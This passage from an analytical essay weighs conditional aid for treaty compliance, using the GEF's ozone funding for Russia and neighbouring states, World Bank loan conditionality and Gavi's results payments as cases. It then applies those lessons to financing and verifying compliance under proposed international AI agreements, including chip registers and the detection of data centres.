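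A plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, since a government that only wants the money can write one too. The benchmarks were also loose at first. The programme allowed Russia to produce 28,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1996, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, and Russia produced 16,770. The parties welcomed this as progress, but a limit so far above actual output did not test whether the government was making any effort.

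The later commitments were more demanding. CFC consumption could not exceed 6,280 tonnes in 1999, about half the 1996 level, and production of CFCs and halons had to end by 1 June 2000. As in other plans of action, Russia would keep its good standing and its aid as long as it worked towards these targets and reported falling consumption, but it risked trade restrictions if it missed them.

### Export limits

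A country that misses a deadline can profit if its competitors have met theirs. In 1992 Russia exported about 25,000 of the 74,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals it produced. Most other industrialised countries had to stop ordinary CFC production in 1996, while developing countries could go on buying CFCs for years. If Russia had been given five years' grace with no export limits, its producers would have had a larger share of a lucrative market.

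The Implementation Committee proposed letting Russia export only to those members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (an association of former Soviet republics) that had the same deadlines as industrialised countries. Several developing countries, some of which competed with Russia in this market, wanted a clear ban on Russian sales to developing countries. Werksman explains that the final decision was ambiguous. It allowed sales within the Commonwealth and required Russia to prevent re-export, but only implied that other sales were forbidden.

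Russia objected and demanded a vote. It argued that the parties should try assistance first, then cautions, and trade measures only after both had failed. The Secretariat replied that established practice allowed a decision to pass by consensus despite a single objection. The parties had overridden an objector only once before, when Japan raised a technical legal point. Overriding Russia meant that a party in breach could not veto measures against itself, and Werksman thinks this precedent may prove more important than the export limits.

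In February 1996 the Russian government nevertheless reported new restrictions on exports to developing countries and said it was seeking to ban re-export through licensing. Werksman suspects, probably rightly, that the GEF's investment was worth more to Russia than the lost sales. The export limits were better evidence of Russia's willingness to comply than its written plan, because they meant losing sales. But a government that was only bargaining might also have accepted them if the grant was large enough.

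It is less clear how well Russia enforced the limits. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 matched the Union's entire legal production for that year. Export licences do little to stop smugglers. A complete export ban would have caused problems too, because neighbouring countries depended on Russian supplies. The Panel warned that they might turn to the black market or ask the GEF for more money, and that idle plants in countries outside the Protocol, such as Tajikistan, might reopen.

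### Paying producers to close

Russia's CFC consumption fell 41 per cent, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Its consumption of all controlled chemicals fell from about 49,000 tonnes in 1992 to 13,955 in 1996. The GEF could have caused little of either decline, because it approved its first Russian project only in 1995 and factories take time to convert.

The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010) confirms that consumption closely followed the economy. From 1990 to 1996, its correlation with Russia's gross domestic product (GDP) was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation. From 1997 to 2000, the correlation was −0.68, so consumption tended to fall as GDP rose. The evaluators credit the GEF and other donors with ending the earlier link. But the second figure rests on four years of data, and it cannot separate the effect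 of aid from the effects of Russia's legal restrictions on production and its preparations to close its plants during those years.

Converting the factories that used CFCs would not by itself stop Russian plants from making them, since producers could look for other customers. A separate agreement in October 1998, the Special Initiative, compensated producers for shutting down production. International donors paid for it through the World Bank, and the GEF contributed $8.5 million. One firm received money for ending production of 6,124 tonnes of CFCs and eliminating the capacity to make them. The firm told the evaluators that the payment was appropriate, although its costs rose because the plant's output of different chemicals was no longer balanced.

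According to the evaluators, the GEF helped remove nearly 29,000 tonnes of production capacity in all. Russia made only 16,770 tonnes of CFCs in 1996, so much of that capacity was probably idle. Removing it was still useful, because an economic recovery could have brought it back into use. Conditional payment also works better for closing plants than for policing imports, because an owner who agrees to dismantle a plant controls the result and an inspector can see whether it has happened.

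Russia ended most CFC production and consumption in 2000. It met its June target for halons six months late. It reported no consumption in 2001 and small amounts in later years, for medical sprays and aerospace, under exemptions from the parties. Elsewhere the evaluators write that production had stopped before 1998, but this must be a mistake, because in late 1998 the parties were still setting a date for production to end.

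### What the GEF paid for

The GEF also provided $48.1 million to end the use of the chemicals in Russia, and some of these grants were too large. The World Bank, which ran the projects, based the funding for two spray-can makers on a capacity of 20 million cans a year, but in 1996 they made 4.3 million and 6 million. Grants also paid for new buildings, a road and four railway wagons at one site. The Multilateral Fund would not have counted these as incremental costs. In Uzbekistan, where UN agencies ran the project, a refrigerator maker received about ten times what the Fund's rules would have allowed, again because the agency used an old production figure.

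The tranche conditions concerned the government's plan, its data and its answers to the Implementation Committee, so Russia could satisfy all of them while a factory received too much money. The firms did not have to inflate a baseline to be overpaid, because the agencies had chosen one from before the collapse.

The GEF Evaluation Office's figures also overstate how much the money achieved. The office counts 25,584 tonnes of consumption as phased out in Russia, using the highest level Russia reported, even if that level came after the project began. Consumption of CFCs and halons was 17,682 tonnes when the World Bank appraised the project in 1996, according to the office's earlier country reports. For the whole region, the office credits the GEF with eliminating only about 19,260 tonnes, less than its figure for Russia alone.

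The total also includes conversions the GEF did not finance. Some firms in Russia and Ukraine failed the World Bank's test of financial viability, while others refused to take it or never applied. Many of these firms later converted at their own expense. The evaluators acknowledge that the GEF sometimes paid for only 30 per cent of a country's phase-out but counted all of it.

The GEF appears to have financed about two-fifths of the 25,584 tonnes of phase-out that the evaluators count in Russia. Dividing the $44.6 million in their cost comparison by that tonnage gives $1.74 per kilogram, but five large spray-can factories cost an average of $3.38 per kilogram, and the remaining projects cost more. The five factories used about 9,500 tonnes, which was 88.4 per cent of the World Bank's target, so the target was only about 10,700 tonnes.

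The viability test made it harder to direct money to the firms that needed it most, because firms with sound finances were more likely to pass but also more likely to be able to pay for their own conversion. But the Bank had good reason to avoid failing firms. In Azerbaijan, where the UN agencies applied no such test, a compressor maker received $2.4 million and later entered bankruptcy protection.

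### Ukraine, Belarus and Azerbaijan

Ukraine's case is better evidence of whether a government was asking for more than it needed, because the parties refused Ukraine's request to keep importing CFCs until 2010 to service refrigerators. Ukraine then committed to ending consumption by 2002. It met that deadline for halons and two other chemicals, and continued to import CFCs until 2005 under an exemption for medical sprays.

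This suggests that Ukraine did not need all the time it had asked for, although the reported imports may be incomplete. CFCs were still on sale when the evaluators visited, customs officers had no equipment to detect them, and the risk of illegal trade appeared high. The GEF also provided $23.2 million for a planned phase-out of 1,464 tonnes. Because Ukraine had both aid and a firm date, the refusal does not show what it could have done alone.

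The results at individual firms were mixed. The refrigerator maker Nord received $9.8 million to eliminate about 500 tonnes of CFCs, and its production then grew strongly until the 2008 financial crisis. A spray-can maker received $3.1 million to eliminate a similar amount, but partly switched to HCFCs, which the GEF's guidelines did not allow. The evaluators estimated that the project helped phase out between 800 and 1,400 tonnes in total, too wide a range to judge whether Ukraine got good value.

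Belarus was another country that Victor considered especially challenging, because it needed costly projects to comply. Its refrigerator maker Atlant expanded after receiving a GEF grant and believed the money had helped it win customers. This is evidence that the grant helped the firm, but we can infer little from it about whether the conditions influenced the government. The evaluators also found that CFC compressors from Belarus were still available in Russia, where repairing a refrigerator with one cost about half as much as buying a new refrigerator. Demand for these compressors therefore continued after one factory was converted, and other suppliers met it.

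Governments often lost interest when the payments stopped. Azerbaijan set falling import quotas for CFCs from 1997 and was supposed to end imports in 2002. Its GEF project finished that year, and the government disbanded its ozone office. Azerbaijan was out of compliance every year from 2001 to 2005 and did not report zero CFC consumption until 2006. When the evaluators asked how much gas the donated recycling machines had recovered, officials could not produce the files. Russia abolished its project office in 2004 and stopped collecting data systematically, but it had less opportunity to slip back because it had already closed its plants.

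Governments that joined the European Union did better. They kept updating their laws after the GEF projects ended because membership required it, and the evaluators consider this an important reason for their success. These countries were also richer and had help from the Union, so the membership requirements may not explain all of the difference.

### Was the money needed?

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel acknowledged in 1995 that doing nothing might speed up Russia's phase-out, because firms that depended on CFCs would go out of business in a shrinking market. The Panel advised against inaction because thousands of people across the region could lose their jobs, and because the parties had supported others in difficulty. On this reasoning, the GEF paid partly for continued employment, which donors may reasonably want to fund but which is a separate goal from protecting the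 ozone layer.

The chair of the Panel's working group, by contrast, expected Russia to be up to four years late without financial help. Russia received help and was more than four years late. This gives no sign that aid made Russia comply sooner than the working group had expected without it. The aid may still have helped, since the forecast was rough and Russia went through a severe financial crisis in 1998. In practice, Russia also received most of the five years it had requested, although the parties never formally extended its deadline. Withholding a formal extension avoided setting a precedent for other countries and left Russia formally in breach, so the parties could keep reviewing its progress.

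Developing countries had a different objection. They feared that former Soviet and Eastern European countries would use up the GEF's money while failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund. The GEF gave Russia $56.6 million, slightly more than Russia had owed the Fund in 1996. It asked Russia to explain how it would deal with the contributions it owed but does not seem to have required it to pay them first. Demanding $54 million from a country that was about to receive $8.6 million would have made little sense. Small scheduled repayments, each a condition for a later tranche of aid, might have met the objection at a price Russia could afford.

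The fear that Russia would use up the GEF's money was less justified. The GEF spent about $183 million on ozone projects in 18 countries from the early 1990s to 2007, and just under a third went to Russia. The council suspended new projects in 1995, which may have helped contain the cost. But the suspension also made countries with worthwhile projects wait while the council settled a dispute about arrears.

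The consumption figures came from the Russian government, and Victor found that the Implementation Committee had so far paid little attention to the quality of countries' data. Smuggling could distort the figures in either direction. If a plant reported its output but smugglers took some of it abroad, the unrecorded exports would make Russia's recorded consumption too high. If the plant also hid the output, neither the production nor the consumption figures would include it. The closure of production is therefore the most reliable result, and Russia's annual consumption is less certain.

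### Why Article 5 parties resisted similar terms

The GEF could impose these conditions because Russia had no claim to the money. Article 5 parties did have a claim, because they had joined a treaty that linked their obligations to financial help, and new conditions would have changed those terms. These parties also had later deadlines and were not yet in breach of CFC limits in 1995. Victor adds that some parties resisted a stronger noncompliance procedure because they doubted they could meet the Protocol's strict commitments.

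Russia also had less to gain by threatening to leave. It could have withdrawn after a notice period and made CFCs for its own use, but it would have lost export markets in countries that stayed in the Protocol and annoyed the industrialised countries on whose goodwill its economy depended. China and India had been in a stronger position in 1990, when the other parties still needed to persuade them to join.

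Russia also could not count on much support from other governments. It led one of the groups of countries represented on the GEF's 32-member council, but it had far less voting power than recipients had on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, where they held half the votes. Developing countries competed with Russia for aid and CFC customers, so they had reasons to support stricter terms for Russia than they would have accepted for themselves.

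Article 5 parties later accepted annual targets and verification in their multi-year agreements with the Fund, but they negotiated those targets in return for a grant that covered the whole phase-out. Russia had to accept conditions one tranche at a time, after announcing that it would break its obligations.

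## Whether donors withhold money and recipients report honestly

The ozone funds provide few clear cases of donors refusing to pay a government that broke its terms, but development lending provides far more. From 1980 the World Bank made "structural adjustment" loans to governments that promised economic reforms, usually paying in instalments as the reforms went ahead. Economists have used these loans to test whether donors withhold money when governments break their promises. Most of the evidence on whether recipients report honestly when payment depends on their reports comes from health programmes.

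### Why a donor pays anyway

Svensson (1997), in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, models a donor that gives aid partly according to need. Recipients foresee that reform will make them richer and so reduce their aid. For example, suppose two countries each have an income of 4, which reform would raise to 8 at a political cost of 3. Without aid, both would reform. Now suppose a donor has 12 to give and wants the two to end up equally well off. If neither reforms, each receives 6 and ends with 10. If only one reforms, the donor gives it 4 and the other 8, so both end with 12. The reformer gains 2 at a political cost of 3. It would also gain only 2 if the other country had reformed, so neither does. If both had reformed, each would have ended with 14, or 11 after the political cost, which is more than the 10 they get without reform.

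The donor could solve this problem by promising each country 6 whatever happened. But once one country had reformed and the other had not, the donor would want to move money to the poorer one. This is close to the Samaritan's dilemma. Svensson's model also includes hidden effort, and in it the donor has to commit to paying more when outcomes are good than when they are bad. One of his remedies is to let an agency that is less averse to poverty hand out part of the money, which means poor countries could gain from a less sympathetic donor.

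A donor with no sympathy for the recipient may still pay if it has to spend its budget. Svensson explains in a later survey that donors usually commit money to a country first and decide whether to release it afterwards. By then the money has no other use, so withholding it saves the donor nothing. Many country departments at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, paid out as much as 40 per cent of their annual money in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed there said promotion depended on how their past projects had performed.

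Economists disagree about how much a donor's weak commitment matters. *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* uses a model of aid contracts to argue that conditionality can work even when the donor's commitment is weak. Candel-Sánchez (2014), in *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness*, proposes strengthening the commitment with transfers to the donor that depend on the recipient's policies. For instance, a donor might pay a deposit and get it back only if the recipient reformed, but few governments would agree to be penalized for being too generous.

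### What the World Bank did with its loans

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, used a database of 220 reform programmes. The World Bank's evaluation department judged that 36 per cent of the programmes in their sample had failed, yet the Bank paid out almost all adjustment loans in full. In a related test of 200 programmes, Svensson found no correlation between the share of its loan a government received and whether it had reformed.

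The Bank spent an average of 101 staff weeks supervising each failed programme, compared with 69 for each successful one, probably because staff tried to rescue failing programmes, not because supervision caused them to fail. After allowing for this, Dollar and Svensson found that neither staff time nor the number of conditions affected the outcome. Domestic politics mattered more. Half of the successful programmes had democratically elected governments, compared with about a third of the failures. Dollar and Svensson conclude that donors should look for reformers instead of trying to create them.

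A treaty fund cannot easily follow this advice, because it needs reluctant countries to comply too. The study also does not show whether conditions help a government that already wants to reform, because every programme in it had a loan. Such a government may welcome conditions as a way to commit itself to reform.

The Bank enforced its conditions against some countries. In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2021) examined 97 countries with adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. He counted a government as a friend of the United States if it sided with Washington more often on United Nations votes that the State Department considered important than on votes in general. Among other governments, a rise in inflation of 20 percentage points was associated with the Bank paying about $16 million less that year, compared with a typical payment of $119 million. Among friends, inflation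 made no difference to payments. Friends made up 87 per cent of the observations under this broad definition, so the Bank seems to have enforced its conditions on only a small minority.

Kilby's evidence is indirect because he couldn't see the terms of each loan and instead used inflation and exchange rates as signs of whether a government had complied. But the pattern disappears in years without adjustment loans, as it should if enforcement explains it. He also found little support for the Samaritan explanation, since poverty, war and natural disasters barely affected payments. This test is weaker because it shows whether needy countries received more money overall, not whether the Bank forgave more of their breaches.

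Political pressure also affects what donors ask for, though how much depends on the measure. In *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, Winter et al. (2025) compiled 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021. They found that powerful member states influenced the number of conditions, but found no such influence using a measure based on the agreements' wording. If a major donor's allies get easier treatment, changing how aid officials earn promotion won't be enough. A compliance fund would also need rules that make it hard for one donor to secure exceptions for its allies.

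According to *Is It the Journey That Matters?* (Moll and Smets, 2018), the Bank has since sharply reduced loans with several tranches. It now more often makes single payments, sometimes in a series, after the government has carried out agreed reforms. It can withhold money by not approving the next loan. Moll and Smets find that this lending improved economic policy between 1998 and 2015, and that having at least one relevant reform made a difference but the number of reforms did not.

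Moll and Smets measure policy mainly with scores from the Bank's own staff, who may have a reason to score generously because higher scores bring poor countries more money, so they also used an index from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. A more serious problem is that paying governments after they reform tends to select those that would have reformed anyway. It also suits reforms that cost little, such as repealing an import quota, better than reforms such as hiring inspectors, which some governments can't afford until the money arrives.

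### Making recipients compete

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposes that donors commit money to a group of countries and divide it according to performance. For example, instead of promising 10 units of aid to each of ten countries, a donor would promise them a shared pool of 100. Withholding money from one country would then leave more for the others, so the donor could enforce its conditions and still spend its whole budget. Comparing countries also helps separate effort from luck. If all ten miss their targets in a year when substitute chemicals are scarce, the shortage is a more likely cause than a lack of effort by every government.

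Countries competing for a shared pool of aid might collude, and they could not be sure how much money to expect. Svensson replies that donors can limit the competition by putting only part of the aid in the pool. This would be essential in a compliance fund, because a country that loses the competition still has to comply. The Multilateral Fund has promised to meet agreed incremental costs, which it could not do if a country's grant depended on how other countries performed. A small bonus pool on top of the normal grants might avoid both problems if it rewarded improvement. Otherwise countries with weak institutions might lose every year.

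### Rewarding what can be counted

A fund that pays by results also has to choose which results to measure. In 1991 Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. For example, a customs office might both process import licences and search for smuggled gas, while a fund pays it only for each licence it processes on time. The head of the office will assign staff to both tasks only if the last hour spent on each is worth the same to her. Even a small payment for licences therefore gives her a reason to move everyone to licences. With a flat grant, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and may follow instructions to do both.

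Weak incentives can work better than strong ones when important work goes unmeasured and competes with measured work for staff time. But if checking licences also helps staff to identify smugglers, paying for licence checks will improve both. Aid agencies have the same problem with unmeasured work. According to Svensson, their staff concentrate on budgets, procurement and hiring consultants because supervisors can monitor these more easily than results.

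In the customs example, the office at least processes the licences it is paid for, but a recipient may also be able to raise the figure it reports without doing more of the work.

### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began one of the first large schemes to pay governments by results. It paid them $20 for each additional child, above a baseline, who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments could choose how to spend the money, according to D+C's *Performance-based aid*. Gavi calculated the payments from governments' own administrative figures.

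Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official vaccination figures with household surveys. Governments in 51 countries that received payments from Gavi had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (margin of error 5.7 to 9.2 million). The survey figure would have justified payments of about $150 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child implied by the surveys.

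The gap between official and survey figures does not by itself show that Gavi's payments caused over-reporting, because official figures had also been higher during an earlier campaign that set countries vaccination targets. But after allowing for differences between countries and changes over time, Lim and colleagues found that the gap widened when countries received the payments.

Gavi replied that surveys tend to give lower figures than official records, perhaps because they rely on mothers' memories. Forgetting could explain a steady difference better than one that grew with the payments. If mothers forgot one vaccinated child in ten, the surveys would understate the increase by about a tenth, but the difference was 47 per cent. A better defence is that the payments may have encouraged clinics to record vaccinations they had left out before. Official figures would then have risen faster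 than vaccination without anyone lying, although Gavi would still have been paying partly for better paperwork. Gavi also pointed out that the study had found no misuse of the money.

Gavi chose administrative data because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen governments' own systems. It audited the data, but its auditors followed the records in only four health districts per country, according to Malaria Matters, a health blog quoting the *Washington Post*. Such an audit can show that a clinic's total matches the district's, but not that the children counted were vaccinated.

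In 2008 Gavi suspended further payments while it reviewed the scheme. *Performance Based Financing* (2010), a paper for Gavi's board, proposed closing the scheme once Gavi had met its existing commitments. It also proposed a new scheme for countries with coverage below 70 per cent, which would use estimates from the World Health Organization and UNICEF. This was only a partial correction, because those estimates also draw on countries' reports, and Lim and colleagues had found them too optimistic as well. In 2011 the board decided to merge its cash programmes into one, according to Gavi's timeline.

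Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014) reports that, under the stricter rules that followed, a country had to meet its goals to receive performance payments and also pass checks against the international estimates, independent assessments of its data and periodic household surveys. Gavi changed its cash grants again in 2025. Immunization Economics' *Updated eligibility and transition and co-financing policies for Gavi 6.0* lists the three-year average number of children who have missed their first dose among the factors in the new formula. If a higher number brings more money, as seems likely, governments could now gain by under-reporting vaccination.

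Independent surveys cost money, but official figures can be badly wrong. In Uganda in the mid-1990s, central government accounts suggested that a largely donor-funded grant to primary schools was working well. But a survey of 250 schools, described by Svensson, found that only 13 per cent of the money had reached them in 1991–1995. The government then published the amounts in newspapers so that parents and head teachers could complain if money went missing. By 2001, schools were receiving about 80 per cent, and Svensson attributes a significant part of the improvement to the newspaper campaign. An ozone fund could similarly require governments to publish each company's import quota, since honest importers would have a reason to report competitors who exceeded their quotas.

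### Norway's payments for forests

Forest loss is harder to misreport than vaccination because satellites can detect it. In 2009 Norway agreed to pay Guyana up to $250 million over about five years for keeping deforestation low. Guyana mapped its forest from satellite images, and an outside firm verified the results. The two governments still had to choose a baseline. Guyana had been losing only about 0.03 per cent of its forest a year, so a baseline based on its own past would have left almost nothing to reward. They averaged that rate with a much higher one for developing countries in general, which gave a baseline of 0.275 per cent.

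Guyana's forest loss then rose to between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year, and Norway still paid for a reduction. Critics objected that Norway was paying to prevent losses that nobody had reason to expect. But if the baseline were set only by past deforestation, countries that had been clearing their forests fastest would receive the most money, and those that had protected them would receive almost nothing. A compliance fund faces the same dilemma with early movers.

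The agreement also limited the harm from the high baseline. Norway's payments fell once annual forest loss exceeded 0.056 per cent and would have stopped at 0.1 per cent. The baseline affected how much Guyana could earn, while these lower limits determined how much it would lose by clearing more forest. A compliance fund could likewise agree on a generous total grant but reduce it steeply if a country's results worsened.

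### Governments that cannot deliver

If donors withhold money from a government that can't comply, it may lose the officials it needs to comply later. Donors can reduce this risk by providing core funding regardless of results and a separate payment that depends on them.

Core funding can be worth its cost, as the earlier example of a government with porous borders shows. The fund had to pay that government 30 more for success than for failure, because enforcement raised its chance of success only from 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose core funding of 6 pays for enough inspectors that enforcement now raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.8. The fund then needs a results payment of only 7.5. Its expected cost is 6 plus 0.8 times 7.5, or 12, and the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Each additional success costs about 17, compared with 60 without core funding.

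The calculation assumes that core funding creates capacity rather than just replacing the government's own spending. Core funding also leaves less money for rewards. A fund with only 10 to spend would have 4 left after core funding, too little to motivate this government. The results payment should go to whoever decides how hard to enforce, often the finance ministry, so that withholding it doesn't mean dismissing inspectors.

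Donors can allow a grace period before they withhold money. This protects a government that missed its target through bad luck, but the damage from noncompliance continues in the meantime. A government that expects an extension also has little reason to take the deadline seriously. The fund can limit this problem by fixing the length of the grace period in advance and asking for new evidence before extending it.

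Under a cure plan, as with the Multilateral Fund's delayed tranches, the government gets its money once it has corrected its failure. This may leave very little incentive to avoid the failure. For a government that can borrow at 5 per cent, receiving 10 one year late costs only about 0.5, far less than the gap of 7.5 needed in the example. A government that can't borrow may suffer much more from the delay, so the penalty is heaviest for those least able to bear it. Withholding a small part of the money even after the correction would strengthen the incentive, at some risk of penalising a government that had failed through bad luck.

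Donors also find it hard to reserve leniency for the weakest governments. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that 22 per cent of the Bank's projects in fragile and conflict-affected states used waivers or exceptions in the 2019–2025 financial years, compared with 17 per cent of all its projects. Many of these waivers concerned matters such as safeguards and charges, not results, so they are only a rough guide to how a compliance fund would operate.

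### Donors who may not pay

Conditions also lose their force if recipients doubt that donors will pay for success. In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation. The two governments agreed on a first results payment in 2019, but Indonesia still had not received it when it ended the agreement in 2021. Norway paid $56 million in 2022, after the two governments signed a new agreement.

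Recent aid cuts give recipients more reason to doubt that donors will provide the money. Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 policy package disappoints as prospects for IDA countries continue to darken* (2025) reports that the World Bank's fund for its poorest members was set to raise at most $100 billion, well below the $120 billion some had sought. American and British pledges were still pending. In June 2025 the United States announced that it would stop funding Gavi, whose pledging conference that month raised more than $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion.

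Such doubts make conditional aid more expensive. In the example, if a government sees only a three-in-four chance that the donor will have the money, the donor must promise a reward of 10 instead of 7.5. A donor with less money may therefore have to promise more to get the same effort.

When money is scarce, a donor can more easily find another use for what it withholds from one country, so its threat to withhold becomes more credible. But the donor also gains by finding that a recipient has failed, so recipients may suspect that they will lose the money however hard they try.

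Donors can reduce both doubts by paying the money into a separate account before the work begins and letting an independent verifier decide when to release it, but this ties up scarce funds, sometimes for years. Donors also need to agree in advance what happens to money that a recipient fails to earn. If it goes back to them, they still gain when a recipient fails, so it would be better to give it to other recipients or keep it for a later attempt.

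## What aid under an AI agreement would pay for, and which results could be checked

Before donors can attach conditions to aid under an AI agreement, they have to decide what the aid is for. As of December 2026, no AI agreement in force appears to combine binding obligations with a fund that helps poorer parties meet them, so donors have no existing fund to copy. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, encourages parties to help other states join but creates no fund. The United Nations holds an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 (*Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*), and a UN-promoted network for building AI capacity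 started there at about the same time.

Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also launched that month, with 29 signatory countries. If rival organisations offer aid, a government that fails one donor's conditions may be able to turn to another, which would weaken any threat to withhold money.

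### The proposed global fund for AI

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a fund for AI capacity-building in September 2024. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that month, member states asked him for financing options. He replied with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which proposes a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go mainly to countries with little computing power, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, it would pay for basic computing, data, skills and AI models, and for a strategy to use them.

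All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would provide most of them, and technology companies might add 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The report also suggests that creditors could cancel debts in exchange for equivalent investment in AI.

One option in the United Nations report is performance-based grants, which pay when a country reaches targets set in advance. These are modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The report calls them particularly suitable for national strategies and for building institutions. That is doubtful, because a health fund can count the patients a clinic treats, but nobody has an equally good way to measure the strength of an institution. The report's sample milestones, which it offers for debt relief, are a minimum level of computing infrastructure, a set number of trained professionals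 and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy, so writing one would be a visible change, but a government could hire consultants to write it and then not carry it out.

United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's request for financing options, lists a single milestone, submitting the report, and marks it completed even though the fund did not exist. Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for the fund's creation in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The fund appears to have remained a proposal since then.

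Other donors have gone ahead separately. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting to carry out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October, first in five countries. The Secretary-General's report warned that several earlier AI funding announcements had not identified a source for the money.

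### Aid for using AI and aid for controlling it

Nearly all of this money would help countries use AI rather than keep promises about it. Development aid might buy a university computers, while compliance aid might pay an inspector to find out what computers the country has. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism for access to AI infrastructure. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) design a financing scheme around data, computing and algorithms. They call governance an essential enabler but leave it outside the scheme.

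Their procedure could still be useful for compliance. A country would submit a plan with a budget and indicators, and independent experts would review it. If the plan was approved, the country would get initial funding, usually for 12 months, and establish its baselines during that time. Later funding would depend on results. Velasco and colleagues drew these features from nine funds, including the GEF and Gavi, but they call the framework preliminary and say it has not yet been validated for AI. For compliance aid, a year of unconditional money would give a new regulator time to hire staff before anyone judged its work. But a government that set its baseline during that year could make it artificially low, as in the earlier example of the underfunded inspectorate.

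The two kinds of aid overlap, since officials who understand AI can both promote and regulate it. But the two kinds can also conflict. Some draft agreements would require governments to declare any group of AI chips (specialised processors that train and run AI systems) with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a donor that gave a university $1 million worth of chips could create a site with twice the threshold's computing power, and the government would have to register it and open it to inspectors. The donor should probably also pay for monitoring the chips.

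A compliance fund could use the incremental cost rule to separate ordinary investments from costs the agreement creates. The computers are an ordinary investment, since the country might have bought them anyway, while the register and the inspectors are costs of the agreement.

### What draft agreements offer a weak state

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how much a strict agreement could demand. It would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find all groups of AI chips above a set threshold, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would have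 to update its register at least every 90 days. It would also need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise banned research.

The draft sets no later deadlines for poorer countries. A state whose parliament takes a year to pass a law would be in breach before its agency existed. The draft allows voluntary contributions for capacity-building, loosely modelled on a network of nuclear security training centres. The responses it lists for a violation are more monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage or military force. Aid is not among them, whereas the Montreal Protocol's list of responses includes assistance.

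The drafters are this strict because they believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so they cannot offer a weak state ten extra years as the Protocol did. But if the parties can't wait for a weak state, they have more reason to pay for its register before the treaty enters into force.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revises the draft so that members of a governing council, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, which the earlier version had charged to all parties. This would spare poorer parties that cost but would not fund their regulators. The revised budget article also drops the sentence about voluntary contributions for capacity-building.

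In both versions, the main incentive to join is access to chips. Under the later version, sales between parties would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused. This resembles the Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, but would probably be more powerful because few countries can make advanced AI chips. If inspectors could not tell whether a site was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off, so the owner would want the government to pass inspection. But an honest country without inspectors could lose the use of its chips.

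A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues also relies on market access. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, and states could refuse imports of goods whose production used AI in an uncertified country. Certification would give a poor country a reason to build a regulator, but by itself would provide no money for one. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, under which AI safety institutes would audit powerful models and could halt development if they found the risk unacceptable. Camelli and de Mooij point out that many states have no facilities for safety testing, so these states would need aid or the use of someone else's institute.

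Claire Dennis and colleagues, also in 2025, examined benefit sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI systems, the resources to build them or a share of the proceeds. If the purpose is to persuade a country to join the agreement, benefit sharing is a payment for participation, like the lump sum Kerr proposed for countries with strong bargaining power. Providers can withdraw access to AI systems later, which is an advantage over a lump sum. But withdrawing access could harm hospitals and schools that had come to depend on those systems, so donors might hesitate to do so.

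These proposals cover in some detail why a country might want to comply. They cover in much less detail how to distinguish a government that is unwilling to comply from one that tried and failed, or which results should trigger aid payments. The answers depend partly on what inspectors can measure.

### What inspectors can already check

Finding large data centres is the most developed part of AI verification. Scher and colleagues expect sites with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100 chips to be hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence services can probably find sites equivalent to around 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether sites equivalent to 1,000 could be found, and those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

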